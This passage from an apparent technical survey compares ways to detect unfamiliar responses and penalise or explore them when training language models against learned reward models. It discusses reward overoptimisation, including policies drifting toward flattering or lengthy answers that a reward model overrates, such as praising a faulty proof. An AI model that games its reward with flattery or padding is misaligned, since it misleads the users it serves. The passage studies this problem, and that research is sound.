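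Those experiments compared the score with Mahalanobis distance on the same embeddings, using unfamiliar image collections, which shared no classes with the training data. They used five such collections for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images with 50,000 for training, and four for ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes. The table gives the average share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. Contrastive training pulls images of the same class together in the embedding space.

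| Network | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive training | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 87.4% | 54.7% |
| ImageNet, contrastive training | 63.2% | 38.5% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 63.2% | 38.0% |

The neighbour distance did better on average in every comparison, but not on every collection of unfamiliar images. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five collections. On street-view house numbers, it accepted 9% of the images, against 28% for the neighbour distance. Its average was worse because it did very badly on the other two collections, accepting 84% of the images in one collection of scenes, against 48%. With the vision transformer, the closest of these networks to a language model, the neighbour distance was better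 on all four collections.

Dropping the assumption about shape doesn't guarantee better detection. Sun and colleagues also tested other outlier detectors that fit no normal distribution, using the contrastive CIFAR-10 embeddings. Local outlier factor, which compares a point's density with that of its neighbours, accepted 40% of the unfamiliar images, a one-class support vector machine 52% and an isolation forest 65%. All three did worse than Mahalanobis distance, which accepted 16.5%. The quality of the embedding also mattered a good deal. Contrastive training cut the neighbour method's error from 29% to 11%. Reward models are instead trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, which has no term that pulls similar responses together.

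#### Choosing k

With k = 1, a single odd item in the reference set makes any response near it look familiar. Larger values of k are more robust, but a response on a rare topic then has too few close neighbours. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Averaging the distances to the first k neighbours worked about as well as using only the distance to the k-th.

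These datasets contain classes of roughly equal size, whereas topics in preference data can differ greatly in size. If a topic has only 80 responses in the reference set and k is 200, at least 120 of the neighbours must come from other topics. Every response on that topic then looks unfamiliar, even if the reward model handles it well. High-dimensional data also suffer from hubness, where a few stored points are among the neighbours of a great many others.

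Sun and colleagues justify the score as an estimate of density. If n is the number of stored embeddings, m the number of coordinates and c a constant, then

estimated density = k / (c × n × score^(m−1))

so a large score means that few reference embeddings lie nearby. They prove that thresholding the score gives the same decisions as the best possible classifier computed from the estimated densities, provided that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the regions where familiar ones are rare. That is a reasonable assumption about unknown images. It fits a policy in reinforcement learning less well, because training moves the policy's responses towards whatever regions have high scores.

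#### Memory and search

The method requires keeping the full reference set. For 100,000 preference pairs, or 200,000 responses, embeddings of 4,096 numbers take about 3.3 gigabytes at four bytes per number, compared with 67 megabytes for the matrix M⁻¹. An exact search takes about 820 million multiplications per response, nearly 50 times as many as computing the confidence width. *ReMaD* rejects the method for its own use because comparing with individual samples can take a lot of computing resources when the dataset is large.

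In practice the time and memory required may be tolerable. With all of ImageNet stored, Sun and colleagues' method took 10.3 milliseconds per image using a standard search library, compared with 7.0 for methods that use only the network's output. Mahalanobis distance took 35.8, presumably because it measured the distance to 1,000 class means. Storing a random 1% of the images and reducing k from 1,000 to 10 cut the time to 7.0 milliseconds and raised the error only from 38.5% to 39.2% with contrastive training. For the reward model above, 1% would be 2,000 responses, which would take up 33 megabytes. But random sampling leaves fewer examples of rare topics and may omit some topics entirely, which is also a risk with Zhang and colleagues' Gaussian process.

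### Evidence from reward models

There seems to be no published test of nearest-neighbour distance on a language reward model. The score has been available for text since at least 2023, when *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models* defined both it and Mahalanobis distance on a transformer's embeddings. That paper is about detecting unfamiliar text, and it has no reward to check the score against.

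The closest use is in robotics, where *DistAL* (2026) fine-tunes a policy that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. At every step, the reward is minus the distance from the current image's embedding to its nearest neighbours in the training data. The method assumes that situations close to the training data are better, and it adds a large penalty for failing the task because the distance isn't meant to be the only objective. The distance is used as a guide to good behaviour, and the experiments don't test whether it predicts errors in a learned reward.

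A result in *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) shows why the choice of score could matter. The study trained policies with direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. It varied β, which controls how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point. It measured the angle between each response's embedding, taken from the second-to-last layer of a reward model, and a single average of reference embeddings. Each increase in β brought responses closer to that average but increased the disagreement about them within an ensemble of reward models.

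The paper attributes this to an interaction between low diversity and ensemble disagreement. The reference set may instead have been clustered, with the responses near its average falling in a gap between clusters. Distance from the average alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but nearest-neighbour distances for the same responses could. The paper also compares whole policies, so it doesn't show that the most central individual responses were the most uncertain.

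### Prediction error as a measure of unfamiliarity

A second way to avoid assuming a shape is to let a network absorb the reference set. Nothing then needs storing except the network's weights. Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced the idea, random network distillation (RND), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), as a bonus that encourages game-playing agents to visit new situations. One network, the target, has random weights that never change. A second network, the predictor, trains on familiar inputs x to reproduce the target's output:

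unfamiliarity(x) = ‖ predictor(x) − target(x) ‖²

The target's output carries no useful information. The predictor's error is smaller on inputs that resemble its training data because it has been trained on similar ones. Burda and colleagues trained each predictor on the same total number of handwritten digit images, mostly zeros plus a varying number of examples of one other digit. The more examples of the other digit a predictor was trained on, the lower its error on new images of that digit.

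Prediction errors can have causes other than unfamiliarity. A network trained to predict coin tosses will be wrong about half the time, however many it sees. Burda and colleagues avoid this by using a deterministic target, and they avoid errors from a limited predictor by choosing a target it could in principle copy. Errors from imperfect optimisation remain. They also relate the method to ensembles. Each output coordinate behaves roughly like one member of an ensemble, and the squared error estimates the ensemble's variance. But this is uncertainty about predicting a constant zero, so it measures the amount of nearby data and gives no information about how hard the true reward is to predict there.

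### Caution

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adapted the idea to reward models and reversed its sign, so that a large error lowers the reward. Their target isn't random. It consists of the first 10 layers of the reward model itself, and the predictor has to reproduce the hidden state that comes out of them. They call the method caution:

cautious reward = r(x, y) − λ × ‖ predictor(x, y) − target(x, y) ‖²

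The reference set contains responses that the language model wrote to training prompts, an easily obtained substitute for the reward model's own training data. It needs no labels, and the predictor is trained once, on at most 5,000 examples. Scoring a response takes an additional pass through the predictor, which Yu and colleagues say requires about the same order of compute as the reward itself. The method therefore takes much more compute than a distance in the last layer, but less than a large ensemble.

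#### Results with best-of-n sampling

In the experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered reasoning questions, and an open reward model trained on OpenAssistant data chose among up to 512 answers to each question. The true reward was whether the chosen answer was correct. The predictor was trained only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other two test sets, MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (a broad collection of difficult reasoning tasks), show how the method performs on different kinds of prompts. The table gives the best accuracy at any number of samples, then the accuracy at 512.

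| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Prediction error only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Selecting by reward alone leads to clear overoptimisation on all three datasets. On GSM8K, combining the reward with the prediction error removes most of it, although accuracy still falls 1.5 points from its peak. Selecting by prediction error alone reaches 80.3% accuracy at 512 samples, so adding the reward improves the final accuracy by less than a point. On the other two datasets, adding the reward makes selection worse than using the prediction error alone, and on BigBench-Hard it halves the final accuracy.

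This is good evidence that the penalty carries over to unfamiliar prompts. It also shows that λ is difficult to set. In the experiments, λ weighted the standardised error against the standardised reward, from 0 (reward only) to 1 (error only), and values of 0.6 to 0.8 worked best on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues expect λ to need to be larger where the reward model is less reliable, but setting it that way requires knowing how unreliable the model is, and someone who knew that would need the penalty less.

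The gains may come partly from formatting, because the prompts asked for the final answer in a fixed format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the required format first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues note that on easy problems, most responses contain the correct answer but some ignore the format, and the prediction error filters those out. A simple format check might capture some of this benefit, but they don't report one as a baseline. These tasks also don't show how caution would affect open-ended answers, where an unusual response may be better.

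The choice of target made a large difference. On GSM8K, with λ at 0.8, caution reached a peak accuracy of 82.1% and a final accuracy of 81.0%. Classical RND, which uses a random target, reached 78.1% and 74.9%, and the reward alone reached 78.9% and 71.2%. Compared with the reward alone, the random target reduced the fall in accuracy but lowered the peak. Yu and colleagues conclude that the predicted features must be meaningful for the task. In a smaller test with 100 problems, final accuracy rose from 77% with two of the reward model's layers to 84% with ten, the most they tried.

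#### The linear theorem

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution helps in a simplified setting. Each response is a vector y drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The true reward is linear, and its weights θ* lie in a low-dimensional subspace V. The learned weights are θ* + s, where s is a spurious part perpendicular to V. The reward's error on a response is then

r(y) − r*(y) = s · y ≤ ‖s‖ × (distance from y to V)

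by the same Cauchy-Schwarz inequality that gives the confidence width. Subtracting λ times the distance to V, with λ at least ‖s‖, therefore gives a score that never exceeds the true reward.

A linear predictor can find the unknown subspace V if its training data all lie in V. Each gradient step changes the predictor's weights only along directions in V, so outside V they keep their random initial values. After training, the predictor matches the target exactly inside V. Outside V, its error is roughly proportional to the distance from V, provided that it has enough outputs. By the final theorem, the cautious choice falls short of the best available response by an amount that doesn't depend on the number of samples N. The best response's expected reward grows with √(log N), so the relative loss shrinks to zero. Yu and colleagues extend the result to a network with one hidden layer, training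 only its first set of weights.

Plain best-of-n loses a fixed fraction of the attainable reward in this setting. If the spurious part of the score varies as much as the true part, it gets 1/√2, or 71%, of that reward. Its true reward still rises with N, so the theorem doesn't reproduce the fall from 79% to 71% in the experiments, for the reason Gao and colleagues gave about normally distributed noise. The theorem also requires training data confined to V and test responses that fall outside it, but in the experiments both came from the same language model.

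The guarantee concerns distance from a subspace, V, not from the data, which matters more for the argument about clusters. In the example of code and poems, V is the whole line. A linear predictor that matches the target at −10 and 10 also matches it at 0, so its error there is zero, as is the Mahalanobis distance. The theorem for the one-hidden-layer network assumes that predictor and target agree everywhere in V. Only the nonlinearity of real networks could make the prediction error sensitive to gaps, and there is no proof that it does.

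#### The objection that the predictor generalises too well

A predictor could learn to copy the target network even on inputs it never saw, and its error would then be small where a warning is needed. Burda and colleagues raise this objection but reply that standard gradient training did not generalise this far in their digits experiment. However, *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), a later paper on exploration, lists as a serious drawback that the signal disappears over time as the predictor adapts. Autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct their input, have a similar problem. According to *OOD-RL-Bench*, they can reconstruct some unfamiliar inputs too well.

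Yu and colleagues respond by limiting the predictor. They compared predictors that copied the reward model's architecture with simpler ones that had the same width and depth but used standard transformer blocks. The copies had a reconstruction loss of 0.127, about half the simpler predictors' 0.242 to 0.281. But selection with the copies led to lower final accuracy, at 78.4% and 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the simpler predictors. Yu and colleagues infer that the copies had become too good at reconstructing unfamiliar responses.

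The inference is plausible, but the comparison covers one reward model and one dataset, and the reported loss doesn't separate familiar from unfamiliar responses. The comparison also doesn't give developers a rule for how simple to make the predictor. Relying on training loss would lead to the wrong choice, and the accuracy that revealed the problem was measured on questions with known answers.

Training a policy would test the predictor harder than selecting among 512 samples, because the policy can move towards responses that combine a high reward with a low prediction error. Results from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset, are mixed on whether RND holds up. Earlier work found that it did not distinguish unfamiliar actions well enough to penalise them. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, traced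 the failure to how the networks combined their inputs, which made the penalty too hard for the agent to minimise. After they changed this, their method matched ensemble-based methods on a standard benchmark. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, attributed the weakness to inconsistency in RND's bonus and replaced the single random target with a distribution of random networks. Neither explanation has been tested on a language model trained against a cautious reward.

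## The view that unfamiliar responses should be explored or labelled

Zhang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both subtract a quantity that earlier work on exploration added as a bonus. Researchers who study exploration value responses with a large width because labelling them would teach the reward model a lot. In their view, the policy should produce more such responses, or at least somebody should label them.

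### From visit counts to the confidence width

The simplest measure of familiarity is a count of how many times an option has been tried. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) describes a rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown average payouts between 0 and 1. The player computes a confidence interval for each machine's average and plays the machine whose interval has the highest upper end. That machine is close to the best one if its interval is narrow, and playing it gives useful information if the interval is wide. After n plays, the true average lies within √(ln(2/δ)/2n) of the observed average with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, that distance is 0.78 after 3 plays and 0.14 after 99.

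Strehl and Littman extend the rule to problems where an action also affects the situation, or state, the agent faces next. One of their algorithms adds c/√n to the estimated value of an action, where c is a constant and n is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. They prove that, with high probability, the agent acts nearly optimally on all but a limited number of steps.

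The confidence width reduces to this bonus in a special case. Give every possible pair of prompt and response its own coordinate, so that the embedding of a pair is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Such vectors are called one-hot. The outer product of a one-hot vector with itself is a matrix with a single 1 on the diagonal. Summed over the data, these matrices count how often each pair occurs, and the ridge adds λ to each count:

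M = diagonal matrix with entries N₁ + λ, N₂ + λ, …

The inverse has 1/(N + λ) in each place, and the embedding picks out one of them, so

√(eᵀ M⁻¹ e) = 1/√(N + λ)

With one-hot features and a ridge of 1, a response that occurs n times in the data has a width of 1/√(n + 1). The width is 1 for a response that never occurs, 0.5 for one that occurs 3 times, and 0.1 for one that occurs 99 times. Real embeddings overlap, so a label for one response also reduces the width of similar ones, which doesn't happen with one-hot features.

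The bandit rule LinUCB (for linear upper confidence bound) uses the width in its general form. At each round it picks the option with the highest value of

φ̂ · e + c √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

It then observes a reward, adds eeᵀ to M and refits the weights.

Embeddings are one way to generalise counts. Another is the pseudo-count, which Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, introduced because an agent in a large world rarely meets the same state twice. The true count is then almost always zero. The same is true of language, since a policy hardly ever writes the same long response twice. Their method trains a density model, which assigns each state a probability and learns from each one it sees. Let ρ be the probability of a state before the model sees it once more, and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. If the probabilities came from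 a count N out of a total n, then ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one more sighting of a state raises the probability the model assigns to it from 0.03 to 0.04, the pseudo-count is 2.9. If the probability rises only to 0.0301, the pseudo-count is 291, because the model had little left to learn about that state.

Bellemare and colleagues used a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a new state and about 0.05 after one visit. They tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game on which most published agents scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, their agent learned to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. The pseudo-counts were rough. In another game, an agent had been at the starting position about 140,000 times and at the goal 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts ranked the two correctly, but they were only a fraction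 of the true counts and their ratio was wrong.

### Adding or subtracting the width

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses one of three answers to a prompt and receives a noisy numerical reward each time. The widths below come from the one-hot formula with a ridge of 1.

| Answer | Labels so far | Estimated reward | Width | Estimate plus width | Estimate minus width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
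| B | 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

An optimistic learner, which adds the width, gives answer B, while a pessimistic one gives answer A. If each answer brings a new label, the optimistic learner can correct a bad choice quickly. Suppose three more labels bring B's average down to its true value of 0.7. Its width is now 1/√7, or 0.38, so its optimistic score is 1.08. That is below A's 1.1, so the learner goes back to A. If B had been worth 1.2, the learner would have found a better answer than A that the pessimistic learner would never have tried.

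If no labels arrive, the table does not change. The optimist keeps giving answer B and loses 0.3 each time if B is worth 0.7. With thousands of poorly known answers, the loss is likely to be larger, because noise has often raised the highest estimate and the bonus favours the noisiest estimates.

Jin, Yang and Wang analysed the case where no new labels can be collected in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020). Their algorithm learns from a fixed dataset and subtracts an uncertainty term from its estimates. In the linear case, this term is a multiple of the confidence width. Their bound on the loss depends on how well the data cover what the best policy would do, so poor coverage of bad actions does not weaken the bound.

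Whether to add or subtract the uncertainty width depends on whether feedback will arrive in time to correct a mistake. Zhang and colleagues trained their policies against a reward model that no longer changed, so subtracting was right for them. Many developers are in between, because they keep the reward model fixed for one training run and collect new comparisons before the next. They could subtract the width during the run and then use it to decide which responses people should label. This would require only an upper and a lower bound for each reward, and *RewardUQ* builds both from the same uncertainty estimate.

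### Exploration bonuses for language models

In online RLHF, the current policy generates new responses, people or models label them, and training continues on the results. Without an exploration bonus, new kinds of response come only from the policy's randomness. If it generates the best response once in a million attempts, finding it takes about a million attempts. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with 1/β, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Constants aside, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises e^(1/β) from about 22,000 to 485 million.

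In *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume a reward that is linear in known features. They take the most favourable weights in the confidence ellipsoid and show that this adds a multiple of the width of the policy's average embedding to the usual objective. They prove that the total shortfall from the best policy after T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They then use the one-hot argument to replace the width with a count-based term, 1/√(N + λ), which they add to direct preference optimisation (DPO).

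The last replacement doesn't quite follow, because the theorem builds the covariance from differences between chosen and rejected responses, while the count formula needs a covariance built from single responses. If labellers have compared two responses with each other 99 times and the ridge is 1, the count formula gives each response a width of 0.1. When the covariance is built from differences summed over the comparisons, each response alone has a width of 0.71, and only the gap between them has a width of 0.10. The count is therefore better understood as a heuristic that the theorem inspired.

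To estimate N, Bai and colleagues use a method based on coin flips. Each time a response occurs in the data, they pair its embedding with a new random vector of +1s and −1s, and they train a small network to predict that vector from the embedding. If a response occurs four times, the best prediction is the average of its four random vectors, and the squared entries of that average have a mean of about 1/4. For a response that occurs N times, the mean is about 1/N, so the network's output gives the bonus directly. The network has only two hidden layers, of 32 and 20 units, on top of the last hidden state of a frozen language model.

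The bonus is therefore closely related to the width. If the small network were linear and fitted by least squares, the expected average of its squared outputs would equal eᵀ(e₁e₁ᵀ + … + eₙeₙᵀ)⁻¹e, the squared confidence width without a ridge term. In directions that no training embedding covers, however, a linear network keeps its starting weights, as in Yu and colleagues' theorem. If those weights are small, the output is close to zero, which wrongly implies a very large count.

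Their experiments used 60,000 prompts with preference pairs, split over three rounds. In each round, the policy wrote a new response to each prompt, and a small reward model (0.4 billion parameters) ranked it against the two existing responses. The best and worst became the new training pair. The table gives win rates after the third round on AlpacaEval 2.0, which automatically compares responses with reference answers. The corrected rate adjusts for answer length. SELM is a rival method that steers the policy towards potentially high rewards without considering how uncertain they are.

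| Method | Zephyr 7B, corrected | Zephyr 7B, raw | Llama 3 8B, corrected | Llama 3 8B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 22.2% | 19.9% | 33.2% | 32.2% |
| SELM | 24.3% | 21.1% | 34.7% | 34.8% |
| DPO with count bonus | 26.9% | 23.6% | 35.5% | 32.9% |

The bonus clearly helped on Zephyr. On Llama, the corrected rate was less than a point above SELM's, and the raw rate was almost two points below SELM's. The weight of the bonus mattered about as much as the choice between methods. On Llama, weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 gave corrected rates of 33.8%, 35.5% and 34.8%. These results show that a bonus can improve the final policy, but the experiments didn't measure whether it does so by sending labels to responses that the reward model had scored wrongly.

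Several later methods stay closer to the width. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) computes the width from the last-layer hidden states of a frozen policy network, averaged over the response's tokens. It uses features of the response pair and a covariance of past comparisons, which avoids the mismatch in the count formula.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) offers an optional bonus with the same formula as the squared width, but takes the covariance from the other responses that the policy has just written to the same prompt. It first randomly projects each embedding onto 256 dimensions. The bonus measures how much a response differs from the rest of its batch, which gives no information about whether the reward model was trained on anything similar. The batch also has to be large, because eight responses with linearly independent embeddings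 would all get practically the same bonus if the ridge were tiny.

Exploration is easiest to justify when an automatic checker can mark answers right or wrong, because a bonus for a strange wrong answer does little damage if the checker immediately labels it wrong. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists several bonuses for training with such a checker, including some computed from embeddings, hidden states and random network distillation. Exploration is harder to justify for open-ended writing, which has no such checker.

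### Choosing which pairs to label

The width can also guide the choice of pairs for labellers without entering the reward at all. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a criterion from classical experiment design, which *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies to reward models: choose the pairs that most increase the determinant of the information matrix in the embedding space. A larger determinant means a smaller confidence ellipsoid. For a single new pair, let z be the difference between the two embeddings and p the predicted probability that people prefer the first response. If M is the ridge plus the sum of p(1 − p)zzᵀ over the labelled pairs, then

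new determinant = old determinant × (1 + p(1 − p) × zᵀ M⁻¹ z)

The best pair to label is therefore the one for which the squared width times p(1 − p) is greatest. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the two responses are nearly tied.

In the earlier example with response length on one axis and answering the question on the other, the matrix of differences had 1 and 101 on its diagonal. If M is this matrix and p is 0.5, labelling two responses that differ by two paragraphs in length doubles the determinant, while labelling a pair that differs only in whether the response answers the question increases it by 0.25%. A simpler method, uncertainty sampling, picks the pairs on which the reward model is least confident of its preference. It ignores the width, so it can keep choosing two equally good responses that labellers have already compared many times.

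Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of such methods in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, 30 open models supplied candidate responses, and a selection method picked two for labelling. A language model did the labelling, scoring each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The uncertainty estimate came from an ensemble of small heads on a frozen network. Like the confidence width, it captures uncertainty about the head but not about the embedding. The team then used each resulting dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, averaged over four benchmarks for the DPO model and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

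| Choice of pair | DPO model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Best against worst, after judging all 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues count differences of at least 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as significant. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pairs was no better than choosing at random for the reward model and worse for DPO. Choosing pairs with a large expected gap in quality worked much better, and DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs beat DPO on 60,000 random ones.

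This is a problem for the determinant criterion, because a large gap means a small p(1 − p) and so little information about the weights. But that calculation assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the labels correctly. Melikidze and colleagues think that comparing responses with a large gap gives a less noisy signal than comparing two similarly strong ones. DeltaUCB does use uncertainty, because it picks the pair whose gap could be largest given the uncertainty in its estimates. However, judging all 30 responses and choosing the best and worst works almost as well without any uncertainty estimate, though it requires much more labelling. So it isn't clear how much of DeltaUCB's advantage comes from using uncertainty.

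*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) similarly found that active selection struggled to outperform random choice. It compared the two in online DPO with the same labelling budget, using a rule that selected first by policy uncertainty and then by the margin between rewards. It suggests that active selection helps less when a strong pretrained model supplies rich and relevant candidates.

Other work reports large gains. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), the best agent used double Thompson sampling, which draws plausible reward functions at random, based on the model's uncertainty, and collects a comparison between the responses they favour. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) selects responses to maximise a measure of information gain, and its conclusion mentions a potential 1,000-fold gain in data efficiency over offline RLHF. That figure combines gains from using uncertainty and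 from learning online, so it doesn't show how much uncertainty alone contributes.

The tests by Melikidze and colleagues also don't measure overoptimisation, because RewardBench 2 is a fixed benchmark. Labelling unfamiliar responses could delay overoptimisation without improving the benchmark score.

### Strange text and unreliable labellers

The main objection to exploring unfamiliar responses is that most unfamiliar text is worthless. An embedding of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 independent directions. With a ridge penalty of 1, an embedding of length 1 has an uncertainty width of 1 if it points in a direction that no labelled response covers. Some of these directions may correspond to incoherent text, odd formatting or a mixture of languages, and an optimistic learner could use thousands of labels to discover this.

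The bonus does more harm when labels are slow, because the policy can keep moving towards it while the width stays the same. At the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective with β = 0.1, a bonus advantage of 0.5 makes a response e⁵, or about 148, times more likely. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the bonus lengthened Zephyr's answers, since a longer answer can count as new. The average length rose from 1,655 to 1,739 in the last round, but online DPO without a bonus reached 1,717 in the same round, so the bonus was at most part of the cause.

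Using a model as the labeller creates a different problem, because its wrong labels also shrink the width. Suppose the labeller gives high marks to a confident but false kind of answer, and the policy produces three of them. With one-hot features, the three wrong labels reduce the width from 1 to 0.5. The reward model is now more wrong, but the response looks more familiar, so a later penalty on unfamiliar responses would lower its score less. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, the labeller was a reward model far smaller than the policy it judged. Human labellers can also make such errors, and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* predicts that comparing responses will become too hard for them as models improve.

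A competent labeller can rule out gibberish at a glance, and the label also narrows the uncertainty estimate for similar text. A developer can also restrict the choice to text that ordinary models write. Melikidze and colleagues chose among responses from 30 existing models, so no policy was learning to produce odd text for a bonus. This restriction makes labelling safer than adding a bonus to the reward, but it gives up the search for responses that existing models would never write, which is the reason for exploring.

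*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with the case in which no outside labels arrive at all. Its bonus for an answer is

(1 − share of sampled answers that agree with it) × (1 − uncertainty)

If 2 of 16 sampled answers agree, the first factor is 0.875. The bonus is then 0.79 when the uncertainty is 0.1, and 0.18 when it is 0.8. The second factor stops the bonus from amplifying rare, noisy answers. Elsewhere in this literature uncertainty is the reason for the bonus, but here it reduces the bonus. Rarity and uncertainty therefore have to be measured separately, and a single embedding distance could not measure both.

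Another reply is to get better labels quickly, for example from a strong LLM judge, as *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) proposes. If the judge answers during training, an unfamiliar response gets a label before the policy has moved far towards it. But the judge must be reliable on the responses where the reward model isn't, and a judge trained on similar preferences may make the same mistakes.

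## The view that unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Methods that penalise distance rely on the assumption that unfamiliar responses are the ones with unreliable rewards. Sceptics answer that novelty and error are different properties, so a method can detect one well and the other poorly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued this for image classifiers in safety-critical systems in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. These systems need monitors that reject the classifier's mistakes, but many researchers grade monitors on how well they reject unfamiliar images.

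Guérin and colleagues knew which test images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect novelty detector across 27 unfamiliar datasets and two networks. When the unfamiliar images came from classes absent from training, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors, because the rest occurred on familiar images. When the images were blurred, brightened or pixelated, it did worse and also rejected many that the classifier got right. In one example, a moderate change in brightness lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 94% to 80%.

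A classifier always mislabels an image of a new class, because none of its labels is correct. A reward model's score may still be right however strange the response is, so the brightened images are the closer comparison.

### Four kinds of response

Suppose a user submits a proof that there are infinitely many primes and asks whether it is sound, but the proof has a gap. The table gives four possible answers, sorted by how familiar they are and by whether the reward model scores them correctly.

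| | Reward about right | Reward much too high |
|---|---|---|
| Near the reference set | A short answer in the usual format that points out the gap | A long, warm answer that praises the proof, restates every step and calls it complete |
| Far from the reference set | An answer that points out the gap, then proves the theorem with topology, as no answer in the preference data does | Forty headings, each followed by "Your proof is excellent" |

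A distance penalty works well on the short answer and the forty headings. But it also lowers the score of the topological answer, which deserved its reward, and barely lowers the score of the flattering answer. Suppose the topological and flattering answers both score 3, and the penalty subtracts 1 from the topological answer and 0.1 from the flattering one. At the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective with β = 0.1, that difference of 0.9 multiplies the flattering answer's probability relative to the topological answer by e⁹, or about 8,100.

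Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use an image example to show that an error can occur despite a small distance. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images barely better than chance, scoring 0.537 where guessing scores 0.5. The training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats.

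### Errors that come from the labels

Let r̂ be the trained score, r* the true reward, and r_L the score that the same network would reach after unlimited comparisons from the same labellers. Then

r̂ − r* = (r̂ − r_L) + (r_L − r*)

The part r̂ − r_L is estimation error, which comes from having too little data near a response, and distance is a reasonable guide to its size. The part r_L − r* is mostly labelling bias, the mistakes labellers make consistently, and more data does not reduce it. If labellers overrate flattery by 1 point, then with one-hot features, 9,999 labels bring the confidence width down to 0.01, but the error stays at 1. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every pair would reverse the reward model's preferences but, with the embeddings held fixed, leave every distance unchanged.

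A preference for longer responses is probably the best-documented labelling bias. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones across 14 common preference datasets. In the training data that *RRM* (2024) examined, the chosen response was longer about 60% of the time. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 SFT responses with a reward model for helpful and harmless dialogue and found that the scores correlated strongly with length. Many methods use SFT responses as the reference set, so this bias affects the responses they treat as familiar.

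Rewarding longer answers is not always an error. Singhal and Xu (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that a reward based purely on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvements over the SFT model. This could mean that evaluators share the labellers' bias, or that longer answers are often better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people tend to rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones and sometimes explicitly ask for detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which methods that weakened the link between reward and length also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where labellers favoured the longer answer.

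The evidence on flattery also has caveats. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes earlier research in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of human preference. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) considered whether the user's claim was valid. Across three preference datasets, preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. So preference data can teach a reward model to overrate the praise for a faulty proof, but this depends on the kind of claim and who labelled the data.

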